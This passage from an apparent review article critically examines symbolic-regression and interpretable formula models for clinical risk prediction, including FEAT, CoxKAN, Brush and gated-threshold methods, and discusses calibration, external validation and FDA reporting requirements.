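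Most of the formula's terms restate the definition of the condition. The doctors looked for patients on four classes of drug, or on three with repeated high blood pressure readings, and the formula uses blood pressure and counts of visits on three and on four drugs. This makes the formula easy to trust, but it was also easier to find than one that predicts a future event.

### Eleven nodes against 119,760

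La Cava and colleagues tested the models on 300 other patients, 73 of whom had resistant hypertension. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, recall is the share of patients with the condition whom a model flags, and the area summarises the trade-off between them across all cut-offs. Random guessing would score about 0.24, the share of test patients with the condition.

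| Model | Size | Precision-recall area | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEAT | 11 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Logistic regression, LASSO penalty | 130 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Logistic regression, ridge penalty | 331 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Decision tree | 67 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Random forest | 119,760 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Size is the number of nodes for FEAT and the tree methods, but the number of non-zero coefficients for the regressions. FEAT's eleven nodes appear to be its six inputs and five thresholds, without the weights. Its formula is far shorter than the others by any count.

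The forest's advantage of 0.12 is substantial, but the test set is small and the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. In cross-validation on the training patients, the gap was 0.06. For two simpler targets, hypertension itself and hypertension with unexplained low potassium, FEAT came within 0.01 of the forest. Some of FEAT's errors on resistant hypertension came from flagging patients with heart failure or kidney disease, whom the doctors' definition excluded. Longer formulas on the Pareto front contained terms related to these conditions, but they did worse on the validation patients.

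In another test, La Cava and colleagues trained the models on patients from 70% of the primary care practices and tested them on patients from the other 30%. For resistant hypertension, FEAT scored 0.77 and LASSO regression scored 0.78. All the practices belong to one health system, so this is a weaker test than one on patients from a new hospital.

### Where the calcium term came from

The formula included calcium, which no clinical standard for resistant hypertension mentions, so La Cava and colleagues looked for an explanation. They first confirmed that the association was strong, with the odds of a raised maximum calcium 4.4 times higher in patients with resistant hypertension. In the patients' prescription records, they then found that raised levels were associated with more days on thiazide diuretics and beta-blockers, two kinds of blood pressure drug. Diuretics in particular can disturb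 the body's calcium balance.

Cava Lab's *Interpreting a glass-box clinical prediction model of resistant hypertension* suggests that calcium may add to the formula's count of visits on several drugs because health records show what doctors prescribe but not what patients take. High calcium may be a sign that a patient is taking the pills, in which case the high blood pressure is resistant and not merely untreated. Overactive parathyroid glands are another possible explanation, since they raise calcium and often accompany hypertension.

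Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested directly. Comparing calcium with drug levels in the blood could test the adherence explanation. In either case, the calcium term is useful for finding patients, but it gives no reason to think that lowering calcium would lower blood pressure. Six terms were few enough for someone to notice the odd one and investigate it, whereas the LASSO regression had 130, many with no obvious link to hypertension.

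### Twenty-five conditions in intensive care

La Cava and colleagues also applied FEAT to 25 standard tasks from the MIMIC-III database, each to determine whether an intensive care patient has a particular condition. They trained on 35,621 patients and tested on 6,281. A program first turned each patient's series of measurements into between 1,073 and 5,976 summary numbers. The neural network in the last row, an LSTM, took the series directly as input.

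| Model | Average AUROC | Average precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, up to 10 features | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| FEAT, up to 10 features | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression, up to 100 features | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| FEAT, up to 100 features | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Neural network | 0.77 | 0.41 |

FEAT's advantage over regression was largest when the models had to be short. Ten FEAT features did about as well as 100 ordinary features in regression, though this comparison makes FEAT look somewhat more compact than it is, because one FEAT feature can combine several measurements. With 100 features each, the two methods differed by only 0.02 in AUROC, and a doctor cannot take in a formula that long.

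### Heart failure and the Cox model

The Cox model, also used in the study of falls in older people, multiplies a baseline event rate by exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …), where the x's are a patient's characteristics. The baseline rate can change over time but is the same for everyone. The b's are estimated by comparing each patient who has the event with everyone still under observation at that moment, so patients who leave the study early still contribute to the estimates.

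In a plain Cox model, each extra unit of an input multiplies the event rate by the same factor, whatever the input's starting value. Wilstrup and Cave (2022), in *Combining symbolic regression with the Cox proportional hazards model improves prediction*, used symbolic regression to relax this assumption. Their data covered 299 Pakistani patients with heart failure, 96 of whom died during a follow-up of at most 285 days. They chose three inputs that an earlier analysis of the same data had found significant: age, serum creatinine (a marker of kidney function) and ejection fraction (the percentage of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat).

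For each input separately, their program, the QLattice, looked for the formula that best predicted death, using only 1/x, eˣ, log x and √x as functions. These formulas were fitted to outcomes, with no model in between. The search ignored how long each patient had been followed. It returned these log-odds of death for age A, ejection fraction E and creatinine C:

- 0.02e^(0.056A) − 1.5
- −2.1 + 1.6/(0.066E − 0.89)
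- 1.5 − 0.91/(0.42C − 0.084)

The formula for ejection fraction is seriously flawed because its denominator is zero at 13.5%, just below the lowest value in the data (14%). The predicted risk rises from 25% at an ejection fraction of 38% to 83% at 20% and practically 100% at 14%, then drops to practically zero at 13%.

The final Cox model avoids the jump because it keeps only the general shapes:

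log relative event rate = 0.014e^(0.056A) + 0.537/E − 1.515/C

The ejection fraction has to be a proportion here, such as 0.38, although the formula above takes a percentage. Wilstrup and Cave do not say this, but the term would have almost no effect with a percentage. With a proportion, the term makes the death rate rise much more steeply when the ejection fraction is low. A fall from 60% to 40% multiplies the death rate by 1.6, and a fall from 40% to 20% multiplies it by 3.8. In the plain Cox model, each fall multiplies it by 2.7.

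The C-index was 0.75 with the transformations and 0.72 without them, and the AUROC for death within 285 days was 0.82 compared with 0.78. Wilstrup and Cave describe no separate test patients, so they apparently used the same 299 people to choose the inputs, find the transformations, fit the model and score it. Both work at Abzu, the company that supplies the QLattice. An earlier Cox model with all the available inputs and no transformations had an AUROC of 0.81 at 250 days, so the main benefit may be needing only three inputs.

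They also offer a physical interpretation of 1/E. If the heart pumps out a fraction E of its blood with each beat, blood stays inside for about 1/E beats on average. The choice of 1/E is not much evidence for this mechanism, because the search had only four functions to choose from, and any curve that rises steeply at low values of E would have fitted these data about as well.

### Formulas from Kolmogorov–Arnold survival models

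In *CoxKAN*, Knottenbelt, Gao and colleagues (2024) replace the sum inside the Cox model with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, train it on survival data and convert it to a formula. They add two steps to the usual conversion. If a straight line matches a learned curve with an R² above 0.99, they use the line, and if none of the 22 functions in their library fits, they can run PySR on the curve. The formula is therefore distilled from a network built for this purpose and trained on outcomes, so it does not explain a model that somebody already had.

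CoxKAN recovered the true formula for three of four simulated datasets. For the fourth, it returned a formula of the wrong form with a C-index of 0.6901, compared with 0.6902 for the true formula.

Knottenbelt and colleagues then used five clinical datasets. DeepSurv, in the table, is an ordinary neural network for survival data.

| Dataset | Patients | Cox model | DeepSurv | CoxKAN before conversion | CoxKAN formula |
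|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill hospital patients | 8,873 | 0.583 | 0.618 | 0.624 | 0.624 |
| Breast cancer, Rotterdam and Germany | 2,232 | 0.656 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.683 |
| Breast cancer, with gene activity | 1,904 | 0.632 | 0.643 | 0.647 | 0.650 |
| Blood proteins and mortality | 7,874 | 0.798 | 0.795 | 0.797 | 0.796 |
| Childhood kidney cancer | 4,028 | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.720 | 0.722 |

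Conversion to a formula barely lowered the C-index. The formulas beat the plain Cox model on four of the five datasets, by 0.017 to 0.041. In the second row, the training patients came from a Dutch tumour bank and the test patients from a German study, so that result shows how the formula performs on new patients elsewhere.

The published confidence intervals are too narrow to believe. For the 686 German patients, the interval runs from 0.678 to 0.684, but a test set of that size normally leaves an uncertainty of a few hundredths. Knottenbelt and colleagues call a difference significant when two intervals do not overlap, so their claims of significance are unreliable, and the consistent direction of the results is better evidence.

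The formula for the second dataset gives each patient's log relative event rate as the sum of these terms:

- hormonal therapy: −0.21 with it, 0.28 without
- tumour size: −0.07 up to 20 mm, 0.21 between 20 and 50 mm, 0.48 from 50 mm
- menopause: −0.12 before, 0.23 after
- age: 1.8(1 − 0.02 × age)²
- affected lymph nodes: −1.2e^(−0.02(nodes + 0.4)²)
- progesterone receptors: 0.1 cosh(0.002 × level − 1.6)
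- oestrogen receptors: −0.0007 × level

In this equation, having ten affected nodes instead of none multiplies the event rate by about 2.9, but another ten multiply it by only 1.15. In the plain Cox model, the factor is 1.8 for both. The age term is lowest at 50 and equally high at 30 and 70. Knottenbelt and colleagues describe this as a "sweet spot" and see another in the progesterone term, which is lowest at a level of 800. But the program used a hyperbolic cosine for that term, and because this function is symmetrical, the rise in risk above 800 had to mirror the fall below it.

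No term in this formula, or in the formulas for the other breast cancer dataset and for blood proteins, contains more than one input. All three formulas are therefore sums of separate curves, which a Cox model with spline terms can also fit. Knottenbelt and colleagues argue that such a model cannot capture interactions and is harder to read, but they did not test it. It would have been the natural comparison for these three datasets because it would have shown whether the network contributed anything beyond separate curves.

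The formula for seriously ill patients includes an interaction between age and cancer. Risk rises steeply with age in patients without cancer and less steeply in those with metastatic cancer. In patients whose cancer has not spread, risk falls until about age 60 and then rises. Separate Cox models for each group showed age effects in the same directions, although two of the four were close to zero. No library function fitted the curve for this interaction well. PySR produced x − sin(x + tanh(sin(x + 0.2)) − 0.8), where x is a sum of curves in age and cancer status. A plot was clearer than this formula, which Knottenbelt and colleagues concede may not make the model easier to understand.

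Another term in that formula shows how rounding can spoil a published equation. The body temperature term is given as 0.6e^(−572(1 − 0.02 × temperature)²). With these numbers, it peaks at 50 °C and is effectively zero at any temperature a living patient could have. If the unrounded coefficient was nearer 0.025, the peak would be at 40 °C, where a fever might well matter. The accuracy in the table is for the unrounded formula.

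Newer models of this family include *SurvKAN* (2026), *KAPLAN* (2026) and KAN-AFT (2025), which *KAPLAN* cites. *SurvKAN* points out that CoxKAN keeps the Cox model's assumption that the ratio between two patients' event rates never changes, and offers a fully parametric alternative.

### Bloodstream infections in intensive care

Multi-objective symbolic regression searches for formulas that do well on several measures at once. Ferrari, Arina and colleagues (2024) used it in *Using interpretable machine learning to predict bloodstream infection and antimicrobial resistance* to predict which patients had a bloodstream infection on admission to intensive care in London, where laboratory results take two to three days. They fitted the formulas directly to blood culture results. They started with more than 5,000 patients but excluded everyone with a missing value, which left 1,142, of whom 132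 had an infection.

The search minimised both the formula's length and the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes. It also maximised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. The test set contained a fifth of the patients, including about 26 who were infected.

| Model | Inputs | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 24 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Random forest | 24 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
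| AdaBoost (boosted trees) | 24 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Formula with the best AUROC | 3 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Formula with the best F1 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

For infections resistant to at least one drug, a formula with four inputs had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.66 for the best of the other methods.

These are the largest gains over regression in any of the clinical studies here, but several details cast doubt on them. The F1 scores depend on the cut-off. Logistic regression and the random forest classified 88% of patients correctly, the same as predicting no infection for everyone. A lower cut-off would have raised their F1 scores, whereas F1 was an explicit goal in the search for formulas. AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, but with 26 infections it is imprecise. It is also unclear whether Ferrari and colleagues chose the best formula using the training or the test patients. Using the test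 patients would inflate its score.

The published table also contains errors. It gives most of the conventional models a specificity of zero, meaning they flagged every uninfected patient, which is impossible for a model that was right 88% of the time. The figures for the infection formulas make sense only if the column headings are in the wrong order. If they are, the formula with the best F1 detected 54% of infections, and 35% of the patients it flagged were infected. Ferguson and colleagues repeat the zero specificities in their review as an advantage of the formulas.

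There is also a problem in the white cell counts, which averaged 264 in infected patients and 15 in the others. The averages and standard deviations are consistent with a single patient having a count of about 33,000, almost certainly a recording error. Ferrari and colleagues say that inputs to their formulas need scaling to between 0 and 1. If that patient's count was scaled to 1, nearly all the other counts would have been below 0.001.

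The equations appear only in an appendix, and only if they are reasonably short. Ferrari and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say it needs external validation.

### Other scores from the same method

Guidetti and Mandreoli (2024), in *Symbolic Regression for Transparent Clinical Decision Support*, describe further uses of multi-objective search at the University of Modena, including a survival model for liver transplant patients. They also fitted a formula to the outcomes of 2,400 patients with Covid-19 to predict death in hospital from ten measurements taken on admission. They say it outperformed popular machine learning methods and existing scores.

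Another of their projects imitated an existing score instead of predicting outcomes. The Frailty Index measures frailty using 35 variables, which take a long time to collect. To save effort, the group started from 54 yes-or-no indicators and searched for formulas that reproduced the index's values, distribution and ranking of patients. The simplest formula that met their requirements used 16 readily available variables, and they checked that it also agreed with age, quality of life and physical performance. A clinic for people with HIV has built it into its data system, so it is one of the few formulas of this kind in routine use. This approach is close to distillation, except that the original score was already readable.

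According to Ferguson and colleagues, Arina and colleagues reported in 2025 that a multi-objective formula predicted death within a year of major surgery better than regression or tree-based models did, and that it did not overfit.

### Blood pressure and kidney function

A formula from June 2026 estimates the risk of early-onset hypertension in the Tlalpan 2020 cohort. Its 13 inputs include diastolic pressure, weight, anxiety and the time needed to fall asleep, each expressed as a number of standard deviations above or below the cohort's average. *Explainable and interpretable models for predicting early-onset hypertension* works through the formula for a hypothetical patient.

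The example shows how easy it is to misinterpret an explicit formula. One term multiplies HDL cholesterol, which is usually associated with lower risk, by sleep adequacy. The patient is below average on both, so the term is −0.8 × −0.9 = 0.72 and adds to the risk. If higher scores mean better sleep, someone equally far above average on both would get the same increase in risk, although according to the article this would not happen if both values were favourable. Another term, e^(heart rate + weight), is 5 for this patient but would be 55 for someone two standard deviations above average on both.

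Kidney function suits symbolic regression well because doctors already use equations for it and can measure the true filtration rate in a laboratory. Ferguson and colleagues cite a 2011 formula that an evolutionary search produced for kidney transplant patients. It was highly accurate and had less bias than usual when kidney function was poor. They also cite a 2024 study in which Fong and Motani, who developed the local method SLIME, made small changes to an existing kidney function equation, which kept the result close to one doctors know.

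### Comparison with well-built regression

Only the breast cancer metamodel was built to explain a black-box model that predicts patients' outcomes, and it is also the one study whose main text doesn't give the formula. The frailty formula was fitted to reproduce a score that was already readable, and CoxKAN trains a network only to convert it into a formula. The other studies use symbolic regression to build prediction models, so they cannot show how well distillation works in medicine.

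When symbolic regression is used to build models, it has to beat what a competent statistician would do with the same patients, which usually includes curves for continuous inputs, a penalty against overfitting and a sensible cut-off. Wilstrup and Cave compared their formulas with straight-line models, as did Knottenbelt and colleagues. Curves alone can easily improve on straight lines, as they did in the pneumonia study by Caruana and colleagues. La Cava and colleagues used penalised regressions, which are stronger comparators, and their method, FEAT, roughly matched them on resistant hypertension with only six terms. Having so few terms is a good reason to use FEAT where a doctor has to check how the model reaches its predictions.

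Symbolic regression may be most useful for small samples. Ferguson and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Wilstrup and Kasak in which it outperformed classical regression and tree-based models across 240 datasets of 250 points or fewer. However, a model is also most likely to look best by chance when the sample is small, which is a concern for both the heart failure and the infection studies.

Ferguson and colleagues consider the method's added value unproven, and none of this shows otherwise. Several of the existing datasets, including the heart failure records and MIMIC-III, are public, so researchers could run a better test by fitting a regression with splines to the same training patients and comparing it with the published formulas on the same test patients.

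## Clinical scores with cut-points, and the checks before use

Hospital staff often use cut-points instead of smooth formulas. The Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score (CART), for example, gives a patient points for four measurements:

| Measurement | Points |
|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 8 from 21, 12 from 24, 15 from 26, 22 from 29 |
| Heartbeats per minute | 4 from 110, 13 from 140 |
| Diastolic pressure, mmHg | 4 below 50, 6 below 40, 13 at 35 or below |
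| Age | 4 from 55, 9 from 70 |

The maximum score is 57, and a total of 12 or more can count as high risk. A nurse can add up the points without a computer. Treatment guidelines use cut-points too, such as a target of 65 mmHg for mean arterial pressure in sepsis.

Smooth formulas reproduce cut-point rules badly. Suppose a rule adds 1 to a patient's log-odds when blood pressure b, scaled from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.8. The closest straight line is −0.28 + 0.96b, which rises by only 0.02 between b = 0.79 and b = 0.81, while the rule's output rises by 1. A longer formula can get closer with functions such as tanh, but a reader then has to work out the cut-point from its constants. FEAT, the program that La Cava and colleagues used for resistant hypertension, allows comparisons with a threshold, but only inside the terms of a logistic regression. Two newer methods allow thresholds anywhere in a formula.

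### Splits inside a formula

Aldeia, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores*, describe Brush, a genetic programming method that adds decision-tree splits to expression trees. A split has three branches: a condition, a formula for patients above the condition's threshold, and a formula for everyone else. The condition can be a single input or a formula of its own. Brush fits a split in three steps:

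1. It tunes the constants in the condition, if there are any.
2. It tries different thresholds and picks the one that leaves the least variation in the target within the two groups.
3. It fixes that threshold and tunes the remaining constants, using only the patients who reach each branch.

Brush handles the threshold separately because gradient descent cannot tune it. A small change in the threshold usually moves no patient from one group to the other, so the loss stays the same and its gradient is zero. In the blood pressure example, step 2 would find the threshold of 0.8 and step 3 would set the two branches to 1 and 0.

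On the 122 SRBench datasets without a known formula, Brush ranked second on test R², and its formulas were often shorter than Operon's. On the problems with known equations, about 84% of its formulas had an R² above 0.99, with or without noise, and more than half exceeded 0.999. Aldeia and colleagues conclude that Brush recovers about half of the equations, but a formula can have a high R² without having the right form. They acknowledge that splits and extra weights may prevent exact recovery.

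### Rebuilding two hospital scores

Aldeia and colleagues then tested whether Brush could rediscover scores that hospitals already use. They took 10,000 emergency patients from the MIMIC-IV database, calculated each patient's CART score and a simplified Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), and labelled patients as high risk if their score reached a cut-off. Brush had to predict the labels from 77 inputs, although each score uses only four of them.

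With splits, Brush had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.99 for CART and 0.95 for MEWS, compared with 0.78 and 0.88 without them. An ordinary decision tree did better than Brush on these labels, as expected for rules made entirely of cut-points. Trees did much worse on mean arterial pressure, a weighted sum of two pressures, which Brush reproduced almost perfectly. Brush is therefore most useful when a rule mixes cut-points with arithmetic.

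The labels record whether a score was high, not whether a patient got worse, although the paper describes them as deterioration. As in distillation, they follow exactly from the inputs, so they contain none of the randomness of real outcomes.

The published example for CART shows why a readable rule is worth checking. The formula has 62 nodes, and its first rule classifies anyone with a respiratory rate of 21 or more as high risk. Aldeia and colleagues call this consistent with CART, but CART gives only 8 points for a rate of 21 to 23. A 40-year-old who takes 22 breaths a minute and is otherwise normal scores 8, below the cut-off of 12, yet the formula classifies that patient as high risk. The error is hard to see from the formula's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), which was 0.99, but comparing the formula with CART's scoring table reveals it. The formula also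 uses oxygen saturation, which is not part of CART.

### Thresholds in physical units

Deng, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators*, replace the sudden step with a steep curve:

gate(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(x − t)))

Here t is the threshold and s is the steepness. The gate is close to 0 well below the threshold, 0.5 at the threshold and close to 1 well above it. A "soft" version multiplies the gate by x, but it usually predicted less well, so the results below are for the plain "hard" gate. The method has four steps:

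1. The program rescales each input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among the training patients.
2. Genetic programming builds formulas from ordinary operators and gates. It treats thresholds and steepness values as separate types, so a mutation cannot confuse them.
3. For promising formulas, the program makes random changes to each gate's threshold and steepness, and keeps a change only if the cross-validation error falls.
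4. It converts each threshold back to physical units by multiplying it by the input's standard deviation and adding the mean.

For example, if systolic pressure has a mean of 122 mmHg and a standard deviation of 16 mmHg, a learned threshold of 0.25 on the standardized scale corresponds to 126 mmHg.

A reader needs a gate's steepness as well as its threshold. A published formula for NHANES, an American health survey, has a blood pressure gate at 126 mmHg with a steepness of about 16. The gate rises from 0.12 to 0.88 over a quarter of a standard deviation, or 4 mmHg with the figures above, so it works much like a cut-point. In the formula for eICU, an intensive care database covering many hospitals, the gate for the Glasgow Coma Scale has a steepness of only 1.3, so the same rise takes about three standard deviations. Deng and colleagues report a cut-point of 12.3 for this gate, but the formula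 changes only gradually there.

### Agreement with guidelines

Deng and colleagues compared 13 learned thresholds with guideline values, shown in brackets:

| Distance from guideline | MIMIC-IV | eICU | NHANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Mean arterial pressure 69.9 mmHg (65) | – | Fasting glucose 99 mg/dL (100), waist 92.7 cm (88), body mass index 27.2 (25) |
| 10% to 20% | – | Creatinine 1.32 mg/dL (1.5), respiratory rate 20.5 (24), oxygen saturation 76% (92%) | – |
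| Over 20% | Creatinine 1.71 mg/dL (1.2), lactate 4.72 mmol/L (2.0) | Coma scale 12.9 (8), heart rate 79.9 (100), lactate 2.52 mmol/L (2.0) | Triglycerides 29.9 mg/dL (150) |

Four thresholds were within 10% of the guideline and seven were within 20%. Percentage difference is a poor measure of clinical agreement, though. An oxygen saturation of 76% is within 20% of 92%, but it is a medical emergency, and a fever threshold of 44 °C would be within 20% of 38 °C. The guideline value for creatinine also differs between the two intensive care datasets, which affects the count.

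Agreement would also be weak evidence that the thresholds matter for patients' health, because the target in each dataset was a composite risk score derived from the same measurements, not a later outcome such as death. If the score's designers used guideline cut-points, a search that finds them has only recovered the designers' choices.

The thresholds have also changed between versions of the study. *Logistic‑Gated Operators Enable Auditable Unit‑Aware Thresholds in Symbolic Regression* (Deng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) originally reported that five of seven thresholds were within 10% of guidelines and all seven were within 20%. The lactate threshold in MIMIC-IV was then 1.89 mmol/L, just below the guideline value, but it is now 4.72 mmol/L. The comparison methods' results changed too, so the data preparation or settings probably differed between versions.

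Bad thresholds are easy to reject when they are explicit. Deng and colleagues tested the triglyceride gate at 30 mg/dL on its own and found that it counts 99% of high-risk people as high, but also 95% of everyone else. It barely separates the two groups, and they advise discarding it.

### Comparison with AutoScore

AutoScore is an existing program that builds points scores. It divides each input into ranges, gives each range a whole number of points and adds up each patient's points. Deng and colleagues compared how well AutoScore and their gated formulas identified patients with a high composite score. AutoScore had an AUROC of 0.864 on MIMIC-IV and 0.798 on eICU. The table shows how far the gated formulas' AUROC was above or below AutoScore's as the search got longer.

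| Formulas evaluated | Difference, MIMIC-IV | Difference, eICU |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | +0.063 | +0.082 |
| 100,000 | +0.045 | +0.076 |
| 200,000 | +0.044 | +0.145 |
| 300,000 | −0.006 | +0.053 |
| 500,000 | +0.019 | – |

On MIMIC-IV, only the shortest search gave a statistically significant advantage. A longer search should not make a method worse, so the decline suggests overfitting or unstable runs.

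The published results also conflict. After 30,000 evaluations, the gated formulas have an AUROC of 0.927 on MIMIC-IV and 0.88 on eICU in the comparison with AutoScore, but 0.843 and 0.515 in a comparison with explainable boosting machines. The first pair of figures is better than AutoScore's and the second is worse. In the second comparison, the formulas also have an accuracy of 0.896 and an F1 score of 0.945 on eICU. A formula that flagged every patient would get exactly these scores if 89.6% of patients were high risk, but elsewhere the paper gives that share as 59%.

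The boosting machines had AUROCs between 0.996 and 1.000. Scores this high are possible because the target is a function of the inputs, so a model with an AUROC of 0.9 misses much of a known rule. Deng and colleagues accept that their formulas predict less well and present explicit thresholds as the benefit. No one has tested whether clinicians would find a formula with six gates easier to use than a table of points.

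### A score for infections after liver transplants

*SymScore* (Cawiding, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses symbolic regression to produce a points table directly. It is designed to shorten questionnaires while approximating the results of the full versions. It groups similar answers, gives each group points and fits the model under constraints that keep it usable as a table. For several sleep disorders, its tables had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.91, compared with 0.88 to 0.94 for an existing machine learning questionnaire. The tables were slightly less accurate, but clinicians can use them without software.

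Oh, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Risk Equation for Post-Transplant Bloodstream Infection Prediction*, applied SymScore to 245 patients who had liver transplants at one South Korean hospital. Of these, 82 developed a bloodstream infection. The researchers turned the patients' records into about 200 yes-or-no variables, such as whether creatinine was at least 1.2, with cut-points for laboratory tests taken from the hospital's normal ranges. They allowed the search to use only addition, so every possible formula had the form

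log-odds = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x is 1 if a condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is a logistic regression. Each condition multiplies the odds of infection by exp(w), and rescaling and rounding the weights gives a points score.

The search therefore could not discover a curve or an interaction, and it did not choose the laboratory cut-points. It only had to select variables and weights, which LASSO regression also does. For any given penalty, standard software can reliably find the best LASSO solution, whereas genetic programming may miss its own. The fair comparison would be a LASSO regression on the same 200 variables. Oh and colleagues did run a LASSO regression, but on the original continuous measurements, so its lower score may reflect the inputs instead of the search.

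| Model | AUROC on 49 test patients | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.64 | 0.47–0.81 |
| Symbolic regression, 192 terms | 0.63 | 0.46–0.80 |
| Support vector machine | 0.59 | 0.41–0.77 |
| Boosted trees | 0.58 | 0.40–0.75 |
| Symbolic regression, 4 terms | 0.55 | 0.38–0.73 |
| LASSO regression | 0.54 | 0.35–0.72 |

Every interval includes 0.5, so the test does not show that any of the models beats guessing. Only 17 of the test patients had an infection.

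The full formula is also hard to call intuitive because it has 192 terms, almost one for each of the 196 training patients. Oh and colleagues removed the terms with the smallest weights until four were left. This shorter version had an AUROC of 0.75 in validation but 0.55 on the test patients. A drop like this was likely because they had compared many versions and kept one that scored well in validation.

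The four remaining conditions are dialysis before surgery (42 points), a body temperature that stayed below 36.5 °C during surgery (36), creatinine of at least 0.7 (32), and no positive test for hepatitis B core antibody (32). The creatinine condition holds for most healthy adults, so it probably separates few patients. The antibody condition is harder to explain, because the antibody is a sign of past or current hepatitis B and the score therefore assigns a higher risk to patients without evidence of the virus. In a separate Cox regression, hepatitis B genetic material in the blood was associated with a higher risk. Oh and colleagues treat the two findings as supporting each other, although they seem to conflict.

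### Good ranking with wrong risks

Moving an equation to a new hospital can make its predicted risks wrong without changing how it ranks patients. Suppose a second hospital adopts the example equation, −3 + 2a + b + 1.5ab, but the event is less common there at every age and blood pressure, so the correct constant is −4.5.

| Patients | Predicted risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0 | 4.7% | 1.1% |
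| a = b = 0.5 | 25% | 6.8% |
| a = b = 1 | 82% | 50% |
| Average, with a and b evenly spread | 28% | 9% |

The equation ranks the patients in exact order of true risk, so no other formula could have a higher expected AUROC at this hospital. But it predicts three times as many events as will occur. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, they would treat 57% of patients, although only 12% have a true risk above that threshold.

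To check calibration, an analyst can first compare the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the event, which here would be 28% against 9%, and then compare the two within groups of patients with similar predictions. The calibration slope alone would not reveal the overprediction, because the log-odds are wrong by the same amount for everyone and the slope would therefore be exactly 1.

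With an explicit equation, the hospital can fix the problem just by changing the constant to −4.5. If the effects of age or blood pressure also differ there, it will have to refit those coefficients too. Oh and colleagues did not report calibration for the transplant score.

### Other checks before use

A risk equation needs the same checks whether it comes from a symbolic search, a distilled network or a statistician. The first check is to apply the finished equation, without refitting it, to patients from other hospitals and later years. Deng and colleagues trained new formulas on eICU, which they call an external validation cohort, so their results do not show how the MIMIC-IV formulas would perform there. Testing on data from later years also matters, because most of the unexpected relationships in the stroke audit did not hold in later patients.

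A common rule of thumb is that validation needs at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. At the infection rate in the transplant study, meeting it would take about 300 patients, more than the whole study included.

The earlier advice to repeat the search on resampled patients and count the terms also applies to thresholds. Only 11 of the 100 best MIMIC-IV formulas include a gate on mean arterial pressure, according to the supplement to the earlier version of the study by Deng and colleagues. The threshold looks very stable, with half of its values between 69.1 and 70.0 mmHg, but the 100 formulas came from ten runs of ten formulas each, so a couple of runs could have produced all 11. Lactate gates appear in 52 formulas, but their thresholds vary much more.

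Missing data can create a false risk factor. In the transplant study, Oh and colleagues counted patients who had not been tested for an infectious disease as negative for it. The points for having no positive hepatitis B antibody test could therefore partly reflect who was tested. An analyst could check this by adding a separate category for untested patients. An equation's developers should also say what to do when a value is missing at the bedside, because a calculator that enters zero without warning can give the wrong risk.

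Each input must also be available when clinicians need the prediction. The transplant score uses body temperature during the operation, so it can guide care afterwards but cannot help decide whether to operate. If an input depends on the outcome, testing will overstate the equation's accuracy. This problem is called leakage, and the brain bleed question in the first HACHI score is an example. Aldeia and colleagues excluded vital signs that staff recorded after triage to avoid a related problem.

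An equation that works on average can still fail for a particular group, as PREDICT does for older women with several other illnesses. Researchers should therefore check calibration separately by age, sex, ethnicity and major illness, especially when a score uses cut-points. The NHANES waist threshold of 92.7 cm applies to everyone, but guidelines set different thresholds for men and women. A single threshold between the two could flag too many men and too few women.

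### Reporting standards and the FDA

TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist that Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, sets out what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. The items include the handling of missing data, the model's performance, any differences between groups, and enough detail for others to calculate predictions for new patients. The checklist covers only reporting, so a study can follow every item and still describe a poor model.

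A short formula makes it easy to report the model in full, if the researchers also publish the constant and each input's units and coding. The table for the four-term transplant score gives only points, so readers can use it to rank patients but not to calculate their risk. The resistant hypertension formula has the same limitation.

A 2016 US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Aldeia and colleagues cite 2022 guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an example of a setting where a model's recommendations may need justification. In that guidance, the FDA asked developers to describe the algorithm's logic in plain language, along with the data behind it and the results of clinical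 validation. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 to be more lenient about software that offers a single recommendation, but the independent review condition still applies because it is in the law.

A short formula makes the logic easier to describe, but it doesn't provide the other information a doctor needs. A doctor can check that a patient without a positive antibody test gets 32 points, but cannot judge whether those points are justified without knowing how the researchers treated untested patients. A readable formula also doesn't guarantee the exemption, which has other conditions. Under the 2022 guidance, software that calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease or supported time-critical decisions generally did not qualify, however simple its formula.
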